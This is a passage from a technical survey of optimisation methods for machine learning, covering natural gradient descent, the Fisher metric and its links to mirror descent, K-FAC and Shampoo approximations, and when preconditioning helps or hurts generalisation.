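among the changes that fit the data. The density $p$ comes from the random initialisation and controls where along the input the function can bend cheaply. The potential controls how the cost grows with the sharpness of the bend. A quadratic $\phi$ gives back the penalty of gradient flow, so scaling only matters for other shapes. With $\phi = \cosh$, a scaled curvature $g''/p$ of 5 costs about 73, compared with 12.5 under the quadratic $x^2/2$ that matches it for small curvatures. Mirror flow with that potential therefore avoids sharp bends more strongly than gradient flow does.

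## Natural gradient: measuring steps by change in predictions

A mirror descent potential measures distance between parameter settings without accounting for the model's predictions. Two settings can be far apart and give nearly the same predictions, or close together and give very different ones. Take a model of a coin whose only parameter is the probability of heads. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the expected number of heads by 2%, but raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles it. Both moves have length 0.01, but the KL divergence between the old coin and the new one is about 0.0002 for the first and 0.0031 for the second.

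Natural gradient descent measures distance between parameter settings by how much the model's predictions change. Amari (1998), in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, argued that when distance in parameter space is measured this way, the direction of steepest descent is the natural gradient rather than the ordinary gradient.

### From KL to a metric

Suppose a model with parameters $w$ gives outcome $y$ the probability $p_w(y)$, and a small step $d$ moves it to $w + d$. The KL divergence from the old model to the new one is

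$$\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, p_{w+d}) = -\sum_y p_w(y)\,\big[\log p_{w+d}(y) - \log p_w(y)\big].$$

A Taylor expansion of the bracket gives

$$\log p_{w+d}(y) - \log p_w(y) \approx d^\top \nabla \log p_w(y) + \tfrac12\, d^\top \nabla^2 \log p_w(y)\, d.$$

The first-order term averages to zero, because $\sum_y p_w \nabla \log p_w = \sum_y \nabla p_w = \nabla 1 = 0$. Only the second-order term is left:

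$$\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, p_{w+d}) \approx \tfrac12\, d^\top F d, \qquad F = -\sum_y p_w(y)\, \nabla^2 \log p_w(y).$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. It also equals the average of $\nabla \log p_w(y)\, \nabla \log p_w(y)^\top$ over outcomes $y$ drawn from the model's own predictions rather than from the training labels. This form is usually easier to compute. When the model predicts $y$ from an input, $F$ is also an average over the inputs. For the coin, $F = 1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at $p = 0.5$ and about 101 at $p = 0.01$.

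Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence gives the same metric. $\mathrm{KL}(p_{w+d} \,\|\, p_w)$ is the divergence for a step of $-d$ from $w + d$, so it is approximately $\tfrac12 d^\top F(w+d)\, d$. Since $F(w+d)$ approaches $F(w)$ as $d$ shrinks, the two divergences differ only at third order in $d$. Martens (2014) also notes in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that their second-order terms are the same.

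This is why, in the background section, the two directions were nearly equal for similar coins and far apart for dissimilar ones. The quadratic formula is reliable only for small moves. For a jump from 10% to 60% heads, the two directions give 0.55 and 0.75, while the formula gives 1.39.

Using $\tfrac12 d^\top F d$ as the cost in the general step gives natural gradient descent:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\, F^{-1} g.$$

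Among all small steps that change the predictions by the same KL divergence, a step in this direction lowers the loss most.

### Changing the parameters without changing the step

We could equally use the log-odds, $s = \log(p/(1-p))$, as the coin's parameter instead of $p$. This describes the same set of coins, but ordinary gradient descent behaves differently. Suppose 90% of the training tosses are heads and the model starts at $p = 0.5$. With the usual log-probability loss and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on $p$ moves to $p = 0.66$, while gradient descent on $s$ moves only to about $p = 0.51$. Natural gradient descent moves to $p = 0.5400$ when the parameter is $p$ and $p = 0.5399$ when it is $s$.

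The chain rule explains the agreement. Write the old parameters as a smooth, invertible function of new ones, $w = \zeta(s)$, and let $J$ be the matrix of its derivatives. The gradient in the new parameters is $J^\top g$ and the Fisher matrix is $J^\top F J$, so the natural gradient step is

$$d_s = -\eta\,(J^\top F J)^{-1} J^\top g = -\eta\, J^{-1} F^{-1} g.$$

To first order, a step $d_s$ in the new parameters moves the old ones by $J d_s = -\eta F^{-1} g$. This is the step natural gradient descent would take in the old parameters.

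The two steps match only to first order because multiplying by $J$ translates a step exactly only if $\zeta$ is affine (a linear map plus a constant). Otherwise the steps end at slightly different models, and the gap grows with the size of the step and the curvature of $\zeta$. With a step size of 1, natural gradient descent on $p$ lands exactly on 0.9, while on the log-odds it lands on about 0.83. Martens proves that the paths coincide in general only when $\zeta$ is affine or the steps become infinitesimal, so practical versions of the method are only approximately invariant.

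*First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) describes the Fisher metric as "in some sense" the unique one with this invariance, citing a 1982 result by Čencov. The qualification is needed because Martens shows that several related matrices transform the same way. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, generally doesn't transform this way.

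### Why this can be faster

Badly scaled problems are where the choice of parameters costs gradient descent the most time. Consider a model that predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and has two training examples: $(1, 1)$ with target 1, and $(0.1, -0.1)$ with target 0.1. Only $w = (1, 0)$ fits both. The loss is half the sum of squared errors:

$$f(w) = \tfrac12 (w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + \tfrac12 (0.1 w_1 - 0.1 w_2 - 0.1)^2.$$

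Squared error corresponds to treating each prediction as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The Fisher matrix is then the sum of $x x^\top$ over the examples (a sum, to match the loss):

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising both weights together changes the first prediction a lot. Raising one and lowering the other slightly changes the second prediction and leaves the first unchanged. The loss has a curvature of 2 in the first direction and 0.02 in the second.

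Starting from $(0, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.5$, gradient descent removes the error along $(1, 1)$ in one step, but the error along $(1, -1)$ shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its initial size. The best fixed step size still needs about 230 steps, and gradient descent diverges with step sizes above 1. Natural gradient descent multiplies the first gradient, $g = (-1.01, -0.99)$, by $F^{-1}$ to get $(-1, 0)$, so with $\eta = 1$ its first step lands on the answer, $(1, 0)$.

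Ordinary gradient descent can solve the same problem in one step if we change the parameters. With $u = w_1 + w_2$ and $v = 0.1(w_1 - w_2)$, the loss becomes $\tfrac12 (u-1)^2 + \tfrac12 (v - 0.1)^2$. Sohl-Dickstein (2012), in *The Natural Gradient by Analogy to Signal Whitening*, compares natural gradient to whitening, an operation that makes correlated signals uncorrelated and equally strong. In this example, switching from $w$ to $(u, v)$ whitens the parameters.

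Martens attributes the speed of natural gradient descent to $F$ approximating the Hessian. Invariance alone doesn't explain it, and he points out that the geometric picture gives no obvious reason why a natural gradient step should make more progress than a well-chosen ordinary one. In the example above the approximation is exact, so natural gradient descent becomes Newton's method, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss.

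For neural networks with squared error or the usual cross-entropy loss, the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the curvature of the loss when the network is replaced by its linear approximation. Unlike the Hessian, this matrix never has negative curvature, which could send a step uphill or make it infinitely long.

Gradient noise also limits the benefit of better curvature information. Amari proved that natural gradient learning is Fisher efficient, meaning that it eventually estimates the parameters about as precisely as any unbiased method could from the same data. Martens shows that for a quadratic loss, plain SGD with a constant step size reaches the same asymptotic speed if one averages its parameters over the run. Natural gradient can still help training move away from a bad starting point faster, which matters most when the number of steps is limited or when large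 batches keep the noise low.

### Mirror descent and natural gradient at small steps

Natural gradient descent also makes sense with metrics other than the Fisher matrix, and one choice leads back to mirror descent. For a small step, the Bregman divergence is approximately quadratic:

$$D_\psi(w + d,\, w) \approx \tfrac12\, d^\top \nabla^2\psi(w)\, d.$$

If the metric is the Hessian of the potential, $\nabla^2\psi(w)$, mirror descent and natural gradient descent therefore penalise a small step by nearly the same amount. Gunasekar and colleagues show that both converge to the mirror flow of the previous section as the step size goes to zero. In that limit, natural gradient descent on a linear model also ends at the weights that fit the data perfectly with the smallest Bregman divergence from the starting point.

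With the entropy potential, the metric has $1/w_j$ on its diagonal. On probabilities that sum to one, this is the Fisher metric. The two updates are

$$\text{mirror descent: } w_j\, e^{-\eta g_j}, \qquad \text{natural gradient: } w_j\,(1 - \eta g_j).$$

The second is the first-order approximation of the first. The difference is tiny for small $\eta$, but it can change where training ends.

In the one-point example, perfect fits satisfy $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$, and training starts at $(1, 1)$, where the gradient is $(4, 8)$. With $\eta = 0.05$, mirror descent moves to $(0.819, 0.670)$ and natural gradient descent moves to $(0.8, 0.6)$. The logarithms of the natural gradient weights are $(-0.223, -0.511)$. These are not in the ratio 1 to 2, so the weights have left the curve that leads to the nearest perfect fit.

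Even if training follows the continuous flow exactly from then on, it can't return to that curve. The flow multiplies the weights by $r$ and $r^2$ for some $r$, so the endpoint has to satisfy

$$0.8\,r + 2 \times 0.6\,r^2 = 1.$$

This gives $r \approx 0.638$ and an endpoint near $(0.511, 0.245)$ instead of $(0.5, 0.25)$. If every step is a natural gradient step of size 0.05, the errors add up and the run ends near $(0.515, 0.2425)$. The resulting model predicts 1.27 at the new input $(2, 1)$, compared with 1.25 for mirror descent. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that almost any finite first step shifts the limit in this example. A first step larger than 0.125 would make the second weight negative, where the entropy metric isn't defined.

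*Mirrorless Mirror Descent* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and Srebro, 2020) explains the difference by what each method holds fixed during a step. Natural gradient descent fixes both the gradient and the metric at their starting values, so it moves in a straight line. Mirror descent fixes only the gradient and lets the metric change along the way. In the example, holding the gradient at $(4, 8)$ while the metric changes gives exactly $w_j e^{-\eta g_j}$.

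This difference is another case of invariance failing at finite steps. Natural gradient descent on the logarithms of the weights, with the metric converted to those coordinates, is identical to mirror descent at every step size. Raskutti and Mukherjee proved the general version in *The Information Geometry of Mirror Descent* (2013), showing that mirror descent is natural gradient descent on the dual variables. So both methods take straight steps, but in different coordinates, and a finite step that is straight in one set of coordinates is curved in the other.

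The correspondence requires the metric to be the Hessian of some potential, and many metrics aren't. A metric $H(w)$ can be one only if $\partial H_{ij}/\partial w_k = \partial H_{ik}/\partial w_j$ for all $i$, $j$ and $k$. The metric $I + ww^\top$ fails this test. A deep network's Fisher matrix isn't guaranteed to pass it, so the theorem about the nearest perfect fit doesn't automatically apply, even for very small steps.

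### Approximating the matrix in large networks

A model with $n$ parameters has a Fisher matrix with $n^2$ entries. A single 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has about 17 million weights, so its part of the Fisher matrix would have about 280 trillion entries. For large networks, the Fisher matrix therefore has to be approximated.

The approximation that takes the least compute keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, as Adam roughly does. This corrects for weights on different scales but ignores how they interact. In the two-parameter example, both diagonal entries are 1.01, so a diagonal preconditioner rescales both weights equally and is no faster than gradient descent.

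K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, treats each layer separately but keeps interactions within it. Let $h$ be the layer's input and $\delta$ the derivative of the log-probability with respect to its output. The derivative with respect to the weights is then $\delta h^\top$, and the layer's Fisher entries are averages of products $\delta_i \delta_k h_j h_l$. K-FAC replaces each of these averages by the product of two separate averages, one over the $\delta$ terms and one over the $h$ terms. With $A$ the average of $hh^\top$ and $S$ the average of $\delta\delta^\top$, the update for a gradient matrix $G$ is

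$$W_{k+1} = W_k - \eta\, S^{-1} G A^{-1}.$$

For the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, this replaces 280 trillion entries with about 34 million. It ignores all interactions between layers and any dependence between the inputs and the derivatives. Suppose a single weight has input $h = 2$ and derivative $\delta = 0$ on half the examples, and $h = 0$ and $\delta = 2$ on the rest. The true Fisher entry is zero because small changes to the weight never affect the predictions, but K-FAC assigns it $2 \times 2 = 4$.

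Shampoo builds its two matrices from the weight gradients, so it doesn't need to track $h$ and $\delta$ separately:

$$L_k = L_{k-1} + G_k G_k^\top, \quad R_k = R_{k-1} + G_k^\top G_k, \quad W_{k+1} = W_k - \eta\, L_k^{-1/4} G_k R_k^{-1/4}.$$

Current versions of Shampoo use running averages instead of sums. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) note in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* that Shampoo came from AdaGrad, an optimiser that rescales updates using accumulated past gradients, but can also approximate the Gauss–Newton matrix.

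Shampoo's gradients come from the training labels, whereas the Fisher matrix averages over labels drawn from the model. Martens shows why using the training labels instead, which gives the empirical Fisher, can be harmful. For the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, the true Fisher value is 1, so a natural gradient step of size 1 from $\theta = 0.1$ lands on the minimum. The empirical Fisher is the squared gradient, $\theta^2 = 0.01$, so the same step overshoots to $-9.9$. Shampoo's fractional powers make the problem milder. In one dimension, with no memory of past gradients, its step has the same length however small the gradient is. The step therefore doesn't grow near the minimum, but Shampoo settles there only if the step size shrinks over time.

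Even two factors per layer can be large. For *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA whose feed-forward layers connect 4,096 units to 21,504. A weight matrix of that shape has 88 million entries, and its larger Shampoo factor has 462 million. Splitting the weights into blocks makes the factors smaller but ignores interactions between blocks. *DASH* (2026), which describes a faster implementation of Shampoo, uses blocks of 1,024 or 2,048, and larger blocks come closer to full Shampoo.

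Another way to save computation is to update the preconditioner only occasionally, but then it can lag behind the gradients. Khona and colleagues observed this with SOAP, a variant that runs Adam in the coordinates Shampoo's factors provide. The reference implementation refreshes those coordinates about every 10 steps and leaves the current gradient out of the calculation. With very large batches, this caused oscillations. A 621-million-parameter model recovered from them, but an 8-billion-parameter model diverged. Refreshing at every step fixed the problem only when the calculation also included the current gradient.

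All of these methods need protection against directions in which the estimated curvature is close to zero, because dividing by it produces enormous steps. The standard remedy is damping, which replaces $F$ with $F + \lambda I$. In the two-parameter example with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, each step removes 95% of the error in the steep direction and 17% in the flat one. Reducing the error in the flat direction to a hundredth of its initial value takes 26 steps, compared with one for the exact method and 460 for gradient descent. Damping also makes the steps depend partly on the choice of parameters, because $\lambda I$ measures Euclidean distance in those parameters. Martens argues that no fixed $\lambda$ can suit a whole training run, since the region in which the quadratic approximation is reliable keeps changing.

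### Cost and speed in practice

*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reports that simple Shampoo implementations take 50–75% more time per step than diagonal methods. Distributed Shampoo, which shares the matrix work among processors, takes at most 10% more time per step than Adam. When training ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it needed 60 passes through the data to match the accuracy that SGD with momentum reached in 90. Each pass took longer, so training was 1.35 times as fast overall, rather than 1.5 times.

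The gain can also be close to zero. *FOAM* (2026) reports a language-model comparison in which AdamW, the commonly used version of Adam, reached a perplexity of 18.37 on held-out text (lower is better) in 609 minutes. Shampoo with an infrequently updated preconditioner reached 18.26 (0.6% lower) in 630 minutes (3% longer).

Batch size probably accounts for part of the difference between such results, since larger batches make gradients less noisy, which makes better curvature estimates more useful. Khona and colleagues found that SOAP and Muon kept learning efficiently per token with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW became less efficient. Their improved version of SOAP did slightly better than Muon for most of the run. However, they transferred learning rates between optimisers by matching update sizes and didn't systematically tune the small constants that prevent division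 by zero, so small differences between methods may disappear with more careful tuning.

To find out how much the approximations lose, Abreu and colleagues trained language models of up to 150 million parameters with the full Gauss–Newton matrix, which equals the Fisher matrix for their loss. Instead of storing the matrix, they used Muon as an inner optimiser to minimise the quadratic approximation at each step. With batches so large that increasing them no longer helped, the full method reached a fixed target loss in 54 steps, a version that ignored interactions between layers took 78, and SOAP took 292. Most of the gap between SOAP and the full method therefore seems to come from approximations within layers rather than from treating the layers separately.

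These step counts greatly overstate the practical gain. With a batch of 240 million tokens, each Gauss–Newton step contains roughly 1,800 Muon steps, because the inner optimiser uses batches of about 131,000 tokens. Abreu and colleagues estimate that their implementation is about 1.5 times slower than standard training. At batch sizes up to 4 million tokens, its final loss was similar to SOAP's.

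## When natural gradient generalises better or worse than gradient descent

When every training example is new, an optimiser that lowers the training loss faster also improves predictions on unseen data faster. This need not hold for a fixed dataset that the model can fit perfectly, because natural gradient descent and gradient descent can end at different perfect fits. In *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020) calculated exactly how well each fit predicts in overparameterised linear regression. Which method predicts better depends on how noisy the labels are and which features carry the signal.

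### Small parameters or a small function

Let $X$ be the matrix with one training input per row and $y$ the vector of labels. Training starts at zero and multiplies every gradient by the same positive definite preconditioner $P$. Each gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the weights always have the form $P X^\top a$ for some vector $a$. Only one perfect fit has this form:

$$w_P = P X^\top (X P X^\top)^{-1} y.$$

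Gradient descent with a fixed preconditioner $P$, started from zero, reaches the perfect fit with the smallest value of $w^\top P^{-1} w$. This follows from the nearest-fit theorem for mirror descent, because the method is mirror descent with the quadratic potential $\tfrac12 w^\top P^{-1} w$, which has its minimum at zero.

For gradient descent, $P$ is the identity and the fit has the smallest Euclidean norm. For natural gradient descent with squared error, the Fisher matrix is the feature covariance $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$, so $P = \Sigma^{-1}$ and the run minimises

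$$w^\top \Sigma\, w = \mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top x)^2\big].$$

This is the average squared prediction over the data distribution. Gradient descent therefore finds the perfect fit with the smallest parameters, while natural gradient descent finds the one with the smallest average squared prediction.

In the one-point example, with $x = (1, 2)$ and $y = 1$, gradient descent from zero ends at $(0.2, 0.4)$. If the two features are uncorrelated across the data distribution, with variances 1 and 2, natural gradient descent moves along $\Sigma^{-1}x = (1, 2/2) = (1, 1)$ and ends at $(1/3, 1/3)$.

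| Perfect fit | Squared length of the weights | Average squared prediction | Prediction at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent: (0.20, 0.40) | 0.200 | 0.360 | 0.80 |
| Natural gradient: (0.33, 0.33) | 0.222 | 0.333 | 1.00 |

Steepest descent in the $\ell_\infty$ norm also reached $(1/3, 1/3)$ in the background section, but that is a coincidence of these numbers.

Amari and colleagues saw the same contrast in a small neural network with 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, trained on 100 examples. Gradient descent stayed closer to the starting parameters, and natural gradient descent stayed closer to the starting function.

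### Two algorithms with one name

The result for natural gradient descent depends on using the covariance over the whole data distribution, which Amari and colleagues call the population Fisher. Many implementations instead average over the training inputs, which gives the sample Fisher, here $X^\top X/n$ for $n$ examples. An overparameterised linear model has fewer examples than parameters, so this matrix has no inverse. The optimiser has to add damping or use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions where it isn't zero.

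With the sample Fisher, the bias towards a small function disappears. In the one-point example, the matrix is $xx^\top$, and damping gives

$$(xx^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} x = \frac{x}{5 + \lambda}.$$

The step still points along $(1, 2)$, so the run ends at $(0.2, 0.4)$, exactly where gradient descent ends. With more examples, the same thing happens because

$$(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top = X^\top (X X^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

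The right-hand side is always a weighted sum of training inputs, so the parameters stay in the span of those inputs. The path and speed change, but the run again ends at the perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. The population Fisher can take the parameters out of that span because $\Sigma$ contains information about inputs that aren't in the training set.

So two algorithms that are both called natural gradient descent have different implicit biases, and a finding about one may not hold for the other. The terminology makes the difference harder to spot. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) point out in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that some researchers call the sample Fisher the "empirical Fisher", while others reserve that name for the matrix that also uses the training labels.

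Estimating the population Fisher requires extra inputs but no extra labels, because the matrix averages over labels drawn from the model. Amari and colleagues show that the error in the estimated covariance shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\psi}$, where $\psi$ is the number of unlabelled inputs divided by the number of parameters. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many unlabelled inputs, which is a lot for a model with millions of parameters. A structured approximation such as K-FAC could need fewer if its assumptions are accurate.

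*Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks* (Pascanu and Bengio, 2013) describes an early experiment on the Toronto Face Dataset, which has few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Estimating the metric from unlabelled images gave a worse training error but a better test error, which suggested a benefit to generalisation.

### Variance: fitting noise with the smallest function

Suppose each label is the value of a true function $f^*(x)$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error on new inputs splits into two parts:

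$$R(w) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[(f^*(x) - x^\top \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[w])^2\big]}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{tr}\big(\mathrm{Cov}_\varepsilon(w)\,\Sigma\big)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The bias is the error of the average solution over repeated draws of the label noise $\varepsilon$. The variance measures how much the predictions change from one draw to the next.

Natural gradient descent with the population Fisher has the lowest variance of any fixed preconditioner. The formula for $w_P$ is linear in the labels, so the fit to noisy labels is the fit to the clean labels plus a fit to the noise alone. The variance is the average squared prediction of the fit to the noise, which natural gradient descent minimises by the small-function property. In the one-point example, label noise adds an error of $0.36\,\sigma^2$ under gradient descent and $0.333\,\sigma^2$ under natural gradient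 descent.

Amari and colleagues also calculate how small the variance gets. They let the number of parameters and the number of examples grow together, with a fixed ratio $\gamma > 1$ of parameters to examples, and prove that

$$\text{variance} \ \ge\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma - 1},$$

with equality for $P = \Sigma^{-1}$. With twice as many parameters as examples the minimum is $\sigma^2$, and with five times as many it is $\sigma^2/4$. A model with barely enough parameters to fit the noise has to distort its predictions everywhere, so the variance grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

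### Bias: where the signal lies

The bias depends on how the true weights relate to the features. Suppose that $f^*$ is linear and its weights are random, with covariance proportional to $\Sigma_\theta$. Among preconditioners with the same eigenvectors as $\Sigma$, the bias is lowest when the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries of $\Sigma_\theta$ in that eigenbasis. Gradient descent is therefore optimal when the true weights are about equally large in every direction, and natural gradient descent is optimal when they are largest on the features that vary least, with $\Sigma_\theta$ proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$. In real problems we don't know $\Sigma_\theta$ beforehand, so we can't use the theorem to choose the preconditioner.

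A worked case shows how large the differences can be. Let half the features have 20 times the variance of the other half, and let the model have twice as many parameters as examples. The formulas of Amari and colleagues then give these values:

| Source of error | Gradient descent | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Share of signal missed, weight variance proportional to feature variance | 0.12 | 0.50 |
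| Share of signal missed, equal weight variances | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Share of signal missed, weight variance inversely proportional to feature variance | 1.17 | 0.50 |
| Error from label noise, as a multiple of $\sigma^2$ | 2.35 | 1.00 |

With half as many examples as parameters, natural gradient descent recovers half the signal in every case, because it rescales the features to treat all directions alike. Gradient descent favours high-variance features. It works well when those features carry the signal, but when the true weights are concentrated on the low-variance features, it does worse than a model that always predicts zero, which would score 1.

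Noise can change which method generalises better. With equal weight variances and a total signal variance of 1, gradient descent has lower total error than natural gradient descent until the noise variance reaches 0.21, above which natural gradient descent does better.

A misspecified model, meaning one that can't represent the true function, behaves as if the labels were noisy. Amari and colleagues prove this for a target that also depends linearly on hidden features, which are missing from the model's input and independent of the features it receives. In their worked example, each unit of variance in the hidden signal adds 3.35 to the error of gradient descent and 2 to that of natural gradient descent. One unit of each increase is unavoidable because the model lacks the hidden features. In simulations with a quadratic term in the target, natural gradient descent also improved relative to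 gradient descent as the mismatch grew.

### Early stopping and compromises

The comparison so far assumes that training continues until the fit is perfect. Variance rises throughout training, so stopping early reduces it, and this helps gradient descent most because its variance would otherwise be higher. In simulations where the true weights had equal variances, gradient descent with the best stopping time beat natural gradient descent even when the model was badly misspecified. Early stopping doesn't remove natural gradient descent's advantage when the signal is in the low-variance features. For true weights with covariance proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$, Amari and colleagues prove that natural gradient descent still has the lowest bias when each method stops at its best time.

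A preconditioner between those of gradient descent and natural gradient descent can give a lower error than either. For example, $P = \Sigma^{-\alpha}$ gives gradient descent at $\alpha = 0$ and natural gradient descent at $\alpha = 1$. In the worked case with equal weight variances, $\alpha = 1/2$ misses 0.28 of the signal and has a variance of $1.29\,\sigma^2$. At a noise variance of 0.21, the $\alpha = 1/2$ preconditioner has a total error of 0.55, while the other two methods tie at 0.71. Its error is lower than both for noise variances between about 0.06 and 0.76.

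Common optimisers already make compromises of this kind. Damping, as in $P = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}$, moves natural gradient descent towards gradient descent, and Adam divides by the square root of its curvature-like estimate. Developers usually justify both as ways to keep training stable, but in this model they also trade variance for bias.

A compromise between natural gradient and gradient descent can also reach a good solution sooner. Amari and colleagues study kernel regression, which fits a linear model in a possibly infinite set of features. They prove that, with suitable damping, preconditioned gradient descent reaches the best possible error rate in about $\log n$ steps, while ordinary gradient descent needs about $n^{2rs/(2rs+1)}$. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $r$ measures how easy the target is to learn, and $s$ measures how quickly the feature variances decay.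 For $r = 1/2$, $s = 2$ and a million examples, that is roughly 14 steps against 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The right amount of damping depends on $r$, which is usually unknown, and in their simulations the relation between damping and $r$ was sensitive to other settings.

### Tests with student and teacher networks

Amari and colleagues tested whether these patterns hold in neural networks by training small "student" networks to imitate "teacher" networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They split each training set in half, trained the teacher on one half, and used its outputs on the other half as labels for the student. This let them control the noise and the difficulty of the target.

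Every student had two layers and trained on the full batch with squared error. For natural gradient descent, they estimated the population Fisher from 100,000 unlabelled images, some produced by cropping and flipping. They measured the test error once the training error had fallen below 0.2% of its initial value, as a stand-in for training to convergence. The results followed the linear theory:

- **Label noise.** They trained students with 80 hidden units on 1,024 examples and added Gaussian noise to the teacher's outputs. Both methods got worse as the noise grew, but gradient descent got worse faster.
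- **Misspecification.** The teacher was a ResNet-20, a much deeper network than the student. The longer they had trained this teacher, the harder it was for a two-layer student to represent, and natural gradient descent eventually came out ahead.
- **Misalignment.** They built teachers by moving the student's own starting weights in directions chosen with the Fisher matrix. As the change shifted towards directions with low Fisher values, natural gradient descent overtook gradient descent.

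They also varied the number of unlabelled images used to estimate the Fisher matrix. With fewer images, the test error of natural gradient descent moved towards that of gradient descent, especially under heavy noise. The theory predicts this as the estimate moves from the population Fisher towards the sample Fisher. It also predicts another of their results, that compromise preconditioners did best at some noise levels.

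The misalignment result is the weakest of these. Amari and colleagues call the analogy with the linear model "rather superficial" and report that the corresponding effect under early stopping is hard to observe on real data. Early stopping also changed the outcome of the noise experiment on CIFAR-10. When each method stopped at its best point, gradient descent had the lower test error at every noise level. A practitioner who uses early stopping may therefore never see the advantage of natural gradient descent under noise.

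### Later tests

Yoshida and Nitanda (2025), in *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the role of alignment directly. They trained a two-layer network with 256 hidden units on 200 examples with ten input features, and multiplied the first layer's gradients by the $p$-th power of the training inputs' covariance. Setting $p = 0$ gives gradient descent, and $p = -1$ removes the differences in variance between features. Because there are many more examples than features, this covariance has an inverse and should be close to the population covariance. The network is overparameterised because of its many hidden units rather than its number of inputs, so a matrix computed from the training set can still change the solution.

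Values of $p$ near 0 gave the lowest test error when the feature with the largest variance determined the labels, and $p = -2$ was best when the feature with the smallest variance did. This agrees with the linear theory of bias. The results on noise fit less well. In the linear theory, noise favours natural gradient descent wherever the signal lies, but here more noise widened the gap in both cases, including the one where gradient descent was ahead. However, the linear result is for training to a perfect fit, whereas these runs lasted a fixed 10,000 steps and the network isn't linear in its parameters.

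Yoshida and Nitanda also added a different faint noise pattern to MNIST images for each digit class, so that both the shape of the digit and the noise predicted the label. They treated the digit as the high-variance feature and the noise as the low-variance one. Seven optimisers all reached nearly perfect accuracy on validation images of the same kind, but their results differed on test images where only one of the two cues still predicted the label. Gradient descent did better than the second-order methods when that cue was the digit, and worse when it was the noise.

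Uneven features can also stop gradient descent from finding the right internal features at all. Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025), in *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, study a two-layer linear network that predicts $FGx$ when the truth is $F_* G_* x$. The gradient for the first layer is

$$F^\top (FG - F_* G_*)\,\Sigma.$$

The factor $\Sigma$ distorts what the layer learns. If the useful feature is $x_1 + x_2$ and the variances are 1 and 2, the signal in the gradient points along $(1, 2)$ instead of $(1, 1)$. K-FAC removes this distortion because its input-side matrix multiplies the gradient by $\Sigma^{-1}$ on the right. Zhang and colleagues prove that a variant of K-FAC learns the correct features at a rate that doesn't depend on how uneven the variances are.

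They also found that full second-order methods were much slower and much less stable than K-FAC, so K-FAC's advantage here can't come from how closely it approximates the full Fisher matrix.

*Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization* (Buffelli, McGowan and colleagues, 2024) used the largest networks in these tests, with 12 million parameters for MNIST and 147 million for CIFAR-10. Their layers are invertible, which makes exact Gauss–Newton steps practical to compute. With a fixed set of 1,024 images, Gauss–Newton fitted the training data far faster than Adam or SGD. On the full datasets with mini-batches of 1,024, it made quick early progress and then stalled. Adam reached a lower loss on both training and test images, and on CIFAR-10 even SGD eventually overtook Gauss–Newton.

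Buffelli and colleagues attribute the stall to overfitting to each mini-batch. A Gauss–Newton step lowered the loss on the current batch much more than a step of Adam or SGD, but the network didn't learn features that helped on the next batch. Its internal representations barely changed from their random starting values, though this was also true with SGD, so it can't fully explain the stall. Smaller learning rates and weight decay didn't help, and their method doesn't easily allow the damping that earlier approximate versions relied on.

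This result doesn't contradict the theory's argument for natural gradient descent, because that argument uses the population Fisher. A batch of 1,024 images provides no information about most directions in a space of 147 million parameters. Abreu and colleagues got much better results with Gauss–Newton on language models, but they used far larger batches, which reduce how much each step can overfit.

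## Adam, Muon and the norms behind them

Natural gradient methods must estimate their metric from data, which accounts for much of their computational overhead and some of their instability. Steepest descent in a norm that stays fixed throughout training needs no such estimate. Gradient descent, a simplified Adam and an idealised Muon are all steepest descent methods, each with its own norm.

### Three norms and their steps

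Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and another, $v$, of its squared entries:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\, g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\, g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}.$$

The operations act on each entry separately, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If we turn off the averages ($\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0$) and ignore $\varepsilon$, Adam's update is $g/|g|$, so every weight moves by $\eta$ in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. This is sign descent, which is steepest descent under the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

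The averages matter when gradients are noisy. If one weight's gradient alternates between 1 and −1, $m$ stays near 0 and $v$ near 1, so Adam hardly moves the weight, while sign descent moves it back and forth by $\eta$.

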